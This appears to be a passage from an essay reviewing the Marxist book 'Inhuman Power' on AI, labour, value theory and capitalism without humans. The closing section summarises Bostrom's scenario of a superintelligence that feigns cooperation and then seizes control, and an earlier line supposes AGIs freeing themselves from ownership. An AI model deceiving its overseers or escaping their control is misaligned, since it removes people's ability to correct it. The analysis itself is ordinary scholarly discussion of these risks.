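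The way firms are adjusting matters for the autonomists, however. Workers facing redundancy can strike or occupy a plant, but people whom a firm never hired have no workplace in common and may not know that the job would have existed.

### The dispute with left accelerationism

Left accelerationists expect much of the same misery. Carrigan (2016), in *The future of labour in digital capitalism*, quotes predictions from Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams's *Inventing the Future* that include deeper jobless recoveries, growing slums and more insecure work. Left accelerationists differ from Dyer-Witheford and colleagues about what automation makes possible. Their programme, like those of Paul Mason's *Postcapitalism* and Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, assumes that AI and other machines can abolish most necessary work, that people can separate technology built under capitalism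 from capitalism, and that some political force exists to do it.

Dyer-Witheford and colleagues take seriously the possibility that most work will be abolished in the long run. Federici's point about care is a better objection to this than any they offer. Small children need someone with them all day, and a society that automated its offices and factories would still have to decide who looks after them.

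They doubt that technology separates so easily from the system that built it. They draw on a debate about logistics between two Marxists, Alberto Toscano and Jasper Bernes, which *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* summarises. Toscano criticised radicals who treat supply chains only as something to sabotage, and asked how a socialist economy might use them. Bernes replied that modern logistics exists to make labour cheaper. He also rejected sorting technologies into bad ones, like nuclear weapons, and good ones, like antibiotics, because a technology is part of a network, not a tool anyone can pick up. A system that lets a retailer switch suppliers whenever wages rise in one country would be less useful to people who wanted to stop playing workers off against each other.

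In their introduction to the 2021 special issue of New Proposals, Steinhoff and Kjøsen also criticise the political premise, saying that left accelerationism has dropped the conflict between capital and labour and glosses over how capital would come to an end. The omission is serious because the more work AI does, the less workers can achieve by striking. The machinery for a society without work would be ready just as the workers it was meant to benefit had lost their main weapon.

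The accelerationists' best reply begins with Toscano's point that small communes could not run the systems on which billions of people now depend. Any successor to capitalism has to start with the technology it inherits and change it while using it. AI may also be easier to take over than a supply chain. A language model that drafts contracts for a bank can draft them for a tenants' union, and people can retrain it for purposes its makers did not intend. Accelerationists can answer the political premise by arguing that people who lose their jobs can still vote, and that leaving AI to its present owners will not make workers stronger.

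I find no way for the authors to reject separability outright, since they want a communist AI themselves.

"Inhuman Power" has to hold that people can remake AI, though with more difficulty than accelerationists suppose and only after a break with capitalism. It disagrees with accelerationists about how much rebuilding AI needs and whether that rebuilding can begin before the break.

### Communist AI

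*Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* describes the authors' own proposal, in which a movement would expropriate AI capital, place it under collective ownership and run the infrastructure for general use. Working hours would fall substantially, but some labour would remain as the shared work of a free association. Bozkurt adds that workers and subordinated groups would take part in producing and regulating AI.

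A change of owner would not be enough, because a cooperative that still had to undercut its rivals would have the same reasons as a private firm to cut jobs. The authors therefore want to end the pressure to cut costs and speed up circulation, and they see this as the communist element in the proposal.

This is also why they reject combining AI with a universal basic income. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that it would leave a disempowered proletariat inside a system where everything is still for sale. People would buy what they needed from the owners of AI, and they could not strike if the payment shrank. A basic income would help workers refuse bad jobs or stay on strike longer, but only while employers still needed them. But this argument underrates politics, because pensioners cannot strike either, and they defend their pensions quite well by voting.

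Some people far from communism also worry about cash payments. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, who puts full employment ahead of payments to people who have lost their jobs. He would spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services, because tight labour markets let workers demand better wages and conditions. Kjøsen and his co-authors want a society in which nobody needs the bargaining power that comes with a job, which Sperling wants to preserve.

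The authors are not satisfied with AI planning either. Critics of socialism have long argued that planners without market prices could not work out what to produce and how. The authors accept that networks of intelligent machines might solve this calculation problem and assist democratic planning, but according to Bozkurt, they warn against treating this as a direct route to socialism. A computer can find the most efficient way to meet a set of targets, but people still have to choose the targets, and first they have to gain control of the firms.

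That last step exposes communist AI to the authors' own objection to accelerationism. Somebody has to carry out the expropriation, which becomes harder every year if AI weakens workers. The movements in the heptagon are the obvious candidates, but a privacy campaign and a warehouse union have different goals, and both could achieve them without taking over Google.

### Degrowth and the missing ecology

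Khreiche reports that the authors see more promise in ecosocialist and degrowth movements than in a basic income combined with green planning. Dyer-Witheford went further in the interview, stressing that this was his personal opinion. He suggested levelling wealth across the world, slowing growth and putting workplaces and scientific research under democratic control. He argued that a socialism committed to endless growth would keep needing more AI, not least to repair the ecological damage that growth causes.

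In their reviews of the book, Khreiche calls its treatment of ecology "relatively cursory" and Bozkurt asks for a more detailed argument about AI and the climate. Their criticism has since become more serious. Timcke cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will account for more than a fifth of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies by 2030. A collectively owned data centre uses as much power as a private one doing the same work, so communist AI would need some way to decide which computing is worth the electricity.

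Dyer-Witheford took this up in a later book, *Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, written with Mularoni rather than Kjøsen. The book proposes a "biocommunist" planning system that counts both the labour needed to maintain digital networks and their ecological footprint. Planners would then know what to measure, but how much environmental damage an hour of saved labour justifies would remain a political decision.

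### Transhumanism and the 2021 special issue

Dyer-Witheford also told DigiLabour that some of his co-authors were interested in a socialist or communist transhumanism. This is in tension with degrowth, since transhumanists want more technological power over human life while degrowth advocates want less reliance on technology. Kjøsen and Steinhoff pursued the interest in transhumanism in a special issue of New Proposals they edited, *Marxist Transhumanism and/or Transhumanist Marxism?*, dated 2021 but published in January 2022.

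In their introduction, they trace transhumanism to socialist scientists of the early twentieth century, such as Alexander Bogdanov and J. D. Bernal, and argue that its present attachment to capitalism is a historical accident. They want Marxists to separate the two. Under capitalism, competition could make enhancement compulsory, because workers who declined it would lose out to those who accepted. Steinhoff (2021), in *The Oppression of Nature and the Latent Transhumanism of Marxism*, makes the stronger claim that Marxism is inherently transhumanist. Marxists refuse to treat social arrangements as fixed by nature, and Steinhoff thinks that, to be consistent, they must also refuse to treat human beings as fixed.

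The editors also published a direct rejection of their project, *Marxist Transhumanism?*, in which Noonan (2021) argues that Marxists and transhumanists are trying to solve different problems. Marxists want to end exploitation and oppression among people who have bodies, needs and limited resources, while transhumanists want to overcome the limits of organic life itself and ultimately to create an artificial superintelligence without those needs.

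Noonan gives three reasons why socialism cannot be a step towards that aim. First, if something else replaces humans, human society ends, and theories about its best form no longer have a subject. Second, political struggle is about the near future, while he expects superintelligence to take longer than decades and probably longer than centuries. Third, nothing guarantees that a superintelligence would care about human welfare, so people who want to meet human needs have no reason to build one.

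Noonan's argument depends on counting only the complete transcendence of human limits as transhumanism. This definition leaves out social democrats such as James Hughes, who want fair access to enhancements for people who remain human. Kjøsen and Steinhoff could accept everything Noonan says about superintelligence and still defend a Marxist version of this more modest transhumanism.

His timescale now looks too long, given how far AI has advanced since 2021. But a shorter one strengthens his final reason. If superintelligence could arrive within the lifetime of today's workers, its indifference to human needs becomes a problem for politics today, and socialists have to decide whether they want anyone to build it, under any form of ownership.

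## Whether AGI could create value and capitalism continue without humans

Noonan objects that a superintelligence would have no reason to care about human needs. The third chapter of *Inhuman Power*, "Perfect Machines, Inhuman Labour", considers an artificial general intelligence with needs of its own, which it has to meet by working for a wage. Kjøsen had worked on the subject before, in the android paper and in a 2017 draft called "Perfect Machines". The chapter's argument has five steps:

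1. Labour is purposeful, imaginative activity that can turn to any kind of production, and it does not require a human body.
2. An AGI could do it.
3. This alone would not create value, because a machine that a firm has bought is fixed capital, however creative it is.
4. An AGI would create value only if it owned no means of production and had to sell its labour-power to pay for electricity and computing power.
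5. Capitalism could then continue without people.

Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* (2024) cites the android paper for what sounds like the opposite conclusion. According to *The Night Shift*, Kjøsen holds that even sophisticated robots are "dead labour", Marx's term for past work stored in machines, so a world run by self-replicating robots would have no surplus value and no capitalism. The book applies the same reasoning to any machine with an owner in the third step of its argument, and makes the exception in the fourth.

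### Labour without a human body

Marx thought that even a bad architect, unlike the most skilful bee, pictures a structure before building it. He reserved labour for beings that can imagine a product, plan how to make it and then turn to making something else, so he counted working animals as equipment. Adam Smith, by contrast, had called a farmer's cattle productive labourers. *Humans, Robots and Values* (Renaud and Cockshott, 2016) compares the two views in studying what separates human work from a robot's.

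In 2013 Kjøsen described Marx's humanism as a bias that "borders on the vitalistic", meaning it comes close to crediting people with a special life force. *Inhuman Power* takes up this criticism. Bozkurt writes that Dyer-Witheford and colleagues use research on animal behaviour to reject Marx's claim that only humans labour, but keep his description of what labour involves (pp. 115–118).

The authors' main example of a creative machine is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves unlike any a human would play. People would have called a human who made those moves intuitive and highly intelligent. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* explains that AlphaGo's play still does not count as labour, because the program could only play Go. To count a machine's activity as labour, the authors require generality, the ability to do jobs it was not programmed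 to do. They do not require consciousness, since a system might plan and learn well enough without it.

Ramírez Chaves objects that the authors take Marx's concept of labour from only two works, the 1844 manuscripts and *Capital*, and reduce it to a list of mental abilities. For Marx, people who work under capitalism also reproduce the relation between workers and capitalists, and humans make history, cities and states through labour, which no animal does. The objection is good against the comparison with animals but weaker against AGI, because a machine that could do any human job could presumably also negotiate a contract or organise a union.

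Whether such a machine is possible was an open question in 2019, and some Marxists still doubt it. Lohmann (2026), in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital’s Ecology*, calls the claim that "scaling" might produce AGI propaganda. Scaling means training ever larger models on more data and computing power. But the models of 2026 are far more general than those of 2019. One model can write software, do original mathematics and work for hours on an unfamiliar problem. Machines are less versatile at physical work, which matters for a definition of labour that covers every kind of production. The second step is now much easier to believe than when the book came out. This progress does not affect the fourth step, which concerns who owns the machine.

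### The perfect machine

In the earlier example, a machine worth 8,000 hours of labour lasted 1,000 days and passed on 8 hours of value a day. If an AGI of the same price replaced it, the AGI might invent the product, design the factory and run it, but it would still pass on 8 hours a day and add no new value.

Better machines make the problem worse for capital. The chapter's "perfect machine" repairs and copies itself from raw materials it finds around it, like the self-reproducing automata that the mathematician John von Neumann described. If it lasts 100,000 days instead of 1,000, it passes on 0.08 hours of labour a day, and if it lasts forever it passes on nothing. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* says that such a machine could raise surplus value in perpetuity, because it would keep making goods cheaper. But this requires somebody to still be earning wages, because cheaper goods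 raise surplus value by lowering the value of wages.

Slavery is a difficult case for the claim that an AGI can't create value because it is owned. Plantation owners bought people as they bought horses, and sold the cotton those people grew at a profit on the world market. If the claim is right, enslaved workers didn't create value either, and their owners' profits must have come from value created by wage workers elsewhere. Some Marxists would accept that, but anyone who finds it absurd has a reason to think that an owned AGI could create value too.

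### Can machines create value after all?

Many critics reject Marx's rule that machines only transfer value. Cosmonaut's *A Reconsideration of Surplus Value, Machines, and Profit* (2022), a letter to the magazine, reports the economist Steve Keen's view that the rule is arbitrary. In a reply to Wright, also in Cosmonaut, the complaint is that Marx applies a double standard, measuring a machine's contribution by what the machine cost to make but a worker's by how long she works.

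A Marxist can answer that machine makers compete. If a loom earned much more than it cost, firms would build more looms until the gain disappeared, but no firm can manufacture workers to order. This answer works for looms but does not help Kjøsen and his co-authors, because an AGI working for a wage would still be software that firms could copy.

Wright defends Marx's rule but thinks most Marxists defend it badly. In his thought experiment, a taxi driver sits in a closed box and takes instructions from passengers. The company replaces her with a robot that costs the same as her wage. Passengers notice no difference, and the company makes the same profit. Wright says that replying that value is a social relation between people only restates the theory. One could as easily keep the accounts in oil or corn and speak of "surplus oil value".

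Wright's own answer is that human labour has causal powers that other inputs lack, because people can work harder and smarter. A cook can turn out more meals an hour for the same wage, and workers elsewhere can find cheaper ways to produce what the cook lives on. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) disputes this version of the theory. It notes that Wright himself regards humans as very sophisticated machines, which makes it hard to draw a strict line between human and other labour. It also says he repeats bourgeois economists' criticism that Marx made labour the source of value by definition.

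Wright does not think the line between human and machine labour is permanent. He says humans are special only by an accident of "our point in history", and that materialists should accept that machines could in principle do all human labour. An AI that discovers a cheaper way to produce food is already working smarter in his sense. His defence of Marx therefore allows that an AGI could create value, apparently without having to earn a wage first.

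George Caffentzis, the autonomist who expected lost jobs to reappear in other sectors, distinguishes human labour from machines differently. His essay on why machines cannot create value appears in *En letras de sangre y fuego* (Caffentzis, 2020), a collection of his work that also includes an essay on Marx and Turing machines. He accepts that computers can mechanise mental work as engines mechanised physical work, so skill cannot make human labour special. The remaining difference is that workers can refuse to work, while machines may break down but do not go on strike. An employer who buys eight hours of someone's time does not know how much work he will get, and has to obtain it by persuasion or threat.

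Caffentzis's test is closer to the book's than Wright's is. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* says that an AGI would need an antagonistic relation to capital to count as variable capital. If AI companies succeed in building systems whose only goal is to be useful, those systems will pass neither test.

### An AGI that works for a wage

Marx called workers "doubly free". They are free to sell their labour-power, unlike slaves and serfs, and also free of any means of production, so they have to sell it. "Inhuman Power" asks how an AGI could reach this position. It would need the legal standing to make a contract. It would also have to lack the resources it runs on, so that it had to buy electricity and computing power as a human worker buys food. Bozkurt cites pages 135 to 138 for this change from fixed capital to proletarian.

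Suppose that the AGI works 24 hours a day and needs goods worth 2 hours. If its hours count like human ones:

24 (new value) − 2 (wage) = 22 (surplus)

The human worker in the earlier example yielded a surplus of 4 hours. The AGI's wage of 2 hours has to cover everything it needs, including its hardware. If it had to replace hardware worth 8,000 hours every 1,000 days out of its wage, that wage would have to rise to 10 hours and the surplus would fall to 14.

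Counting an AGI's hours like human hours is a large assumption. People work at roughly similar speeds, so an hour is a usable unit of labour, but software has no natural speed. Two copies of an AGI running for an hour may do the same work as one copy running twice as fast for an hour, but the two copies have worked two hours in total and the fast copy only one. Marx allowed more intense labour to count for more, so a defender could credit the fast copy with two hours as well. But then the real unit is the amount of computation. As in Wright's "surplus oil value" problem, it becomes hard to say why value should be measured in labour rather than electricity.

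### Why free a machine that a firm can own?

*Inhuman Power* opens with the Vancouver start-up Sanctuary, which wants to build humanoid robots with human-like intelligence. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues quote its owner, Geordie Rose, as saying that success would be "the most valuable thing ever created" and would alter the basis of capitalism. Sanctuary hopes to own such robots rather than hire them.

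To see why, suppose with the same figures that other firms still use human labour and that an AGI's daily output sells for the equivalent of 24 hours. A firm that owns the AGI pays 8 for wear and 2 for electricity and computing, and keeps 14. If the AGI were instead a free wage worker that had to maintain its own hardware, the firm would pay it 10 and also keep 14. In Marx's theory, the owned AGI captures value that workers created elsewhere, while the waged one creates the value itself, but the firm's accounts look the same in both cases. The only practical difference is that the free AGI can ask for higher wages or leave.

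If every firm uses AGIs and may own them, competition pushes the price of the output down towards 10, and on Marx's premises the surplus disappears. Employers as a group would be better off with waged AGIs, but any one of them could undercut the rest by buying a machine. A waged AGI economy would therefore need a law against owning AGIs, which on this theory would preserve capitalist profit. Campaigners for AI rights might bring about such a law, or AGIs powerful enough to free themselves, but it is hard to see who else would.

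Nothing in 2026 resembles this. Companies own the models they train and charge customers to use them, so the payment goes to the owner, as it does when a builder rents a digger. An AI agent that pays for a service spends its user's money. AI would have to become much less like property before the fourth step could happen, and greater ability alone will not bring that about.

Ramírez Chaves makes the same point with a historical argument. Capitalism began when producers lost their land and tools to somebody else, so he asks whether one AI will expropriate another, and whether AI exploiting AI will replace man exploiting man. He says that *Inhuman Power* discusses these questions without settling them. Kjøsen's account of people as carriers of economic roles offers part of an answer. If AIs can fill every role, some could be owners and others workers, but this doesn't explain how the first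 AI owner would get its property.

If the fourth step fails and the third holds, the book's premises point to a different future. In *Marx after Marxism*, Nesbitt (2017) describes a "posthuman" dynamic in which automation steadily reduces the capacity of living labour to produce surplus value, while the people it displaces crowd into a planet of slums. Capital undermines itself by shedding workers, and the capitalism without humans described in *Inhuman Power* could avoid this only if capital found new workers.

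### Who would buy the output?

A waged AGI would be a customer for electricity and computing power, although in the example these account for only 2 of the 24 hours of value it adds. Human owners could consume some of the rest. If there were no humans, firms would have to buy almost all output from each other, in the form of new power stations, chips and factories.

Capitalism without human consumers isn't contradictory, even if it sounds pointless. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued in the early twentieth century that capitalism could keep growing by building machines to build more machines, even if only one worker remained. The circuit of capital requires only that money return as more money, so nobody has to enjoy the product. The practical difficulty is coordination, because every firm would invest expecting other firms to keep investing, with no household demand to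 steady them if confidence failed.

Capitalism "without humans" could mean capitalism without human workers or capitalism without human owners. In the first case, human shareholders could still live in luxury. The second would require AIs or companies that own property in their own right and answer to nobody. The idea of an AGI that works for wages supports the first possibility but not the second.

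### Obsolescence or competition

People who were neither owners nor workers would be in the position of the surplus population, except that no boom would ever bring them back to work. Khreiche quotes the book's description of humanity in this case "as outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital" (p. 144). Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that the aim of a singularity under capitalist direction is a "successor-species". He added that AI may free capital from humans, rather than freeing humans from capital as some people hope.

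The other possibility is that people change themselves to stay employed. An hour of the human worker's labour costs her employer 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 hours' worth of goods. An hour of the AGI's costs 2 ÷ 24, or about 0.083, which is a sixth as much. To match that price, she would have to live on two-thirds of an hour's worth of goods a day or become so productive that each of her hours counted as six. Implants or genetic changes might achieve this, but the next improvement in AGI would put her behind again. The publisher's line about transhumans working for wages until the heat death of the universe describes this situation.

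The first outcome depends less on Marx's theory than the authors suggest. Even if owned machines create no value and profit disappears, as Nesbitt expects, the owners would still have the machines, the land and whatever the machines made. A Marxist might no longer call this capitalism, but a person with no job and no property would be just as badly off.

### Nick Land's version

The idea that capital might outlive humanity predates *Inhuman Power*. Its most extreme version comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick University in the 1990s and later became a far-right thinker. Khreiche names Land's "The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence" (2014) as the prominent statement of the right accelerationism that *Inhuman Power* explores. As the title indicates, Land thinks capitalism and AI are heading for the same end, or are the same thing at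 different stages.

*Inhuman Power* takes from Nick Land the idea of capital as an inhuman process that uses people while it needs them. Its statement that with AI the market system "assumes a life of its own" is close to his view. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land thinks capital produces ever new feedback loops of technology until AI becomes unstoppable, and he celebrates this. Kjøsen and his co-authors want to stop the process and believe that a communist movement might. According to Ramírez Chaves, their conclusion opposes a "fascist" futurism in the politics and culture around AI.

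Land and *Inhuman Power* also disagree about what capital is. Land treats capital as intelligence that improves itself, so it can do without labour. *Inhuman Power* treats it as a relation between those who own and those who must sell their labour-power, so AGI would have to become a proletarian. This theory is more careful, but it makes capitalism without humans harder to reach because machines would have to work for wages, whereas Land requires only that they get better.

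### Bostrom and gradual disempowerment

The best-known argument that AI could end humanity comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The danger in his scenario comes from an AI system's goals, which differ from ours. The system becomes far more capable than any person or state. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so the system has a reason to take control, perhaps after pretending to cooperate.

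In *Inhuman Power*, people could lose their place in the economy even if every AGI did exactly what its employer asked, because each firm would find it cheaper to manage without them. Making an AI obey its owner would address Bostrom's concern about machines that pursue their own goals, but it might speed up this displacement. Bostrom also considers a future with many competing AIs, in which wages fall below what humans need and the economy may end up rich and technologically advanced with no conscious being left to benefit. This scenario, which he calls a "Disneyland without children", is very close to the book's, though he does not rely on Marx to reach it.

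*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is closer still to Kjøsen's analysis. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these functions, institutions lose their reasons to respond to human needs, and people may permanently lose control without any AI seizing power. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) examines a related "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

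None of these arguments depends on machines creating value, so an economist who rejects Marx's theory can accept them. Kulveit and colleagues also give more weight than the book does to the state, which could stop listening to its citizens once it no longer needed their taxes or military service.

*Inhuman Power* adds an account of why firms would keep replacing people even if nobody wanted the result. It attributes this to capital's need to cut costs and expand, and so proposes ending capitalism. But ending capitalism would not be enough if the cause is rivalry in general, because two communist states that feared each other would also have reasons to hand over their factories and armies to whatever worked fastest.
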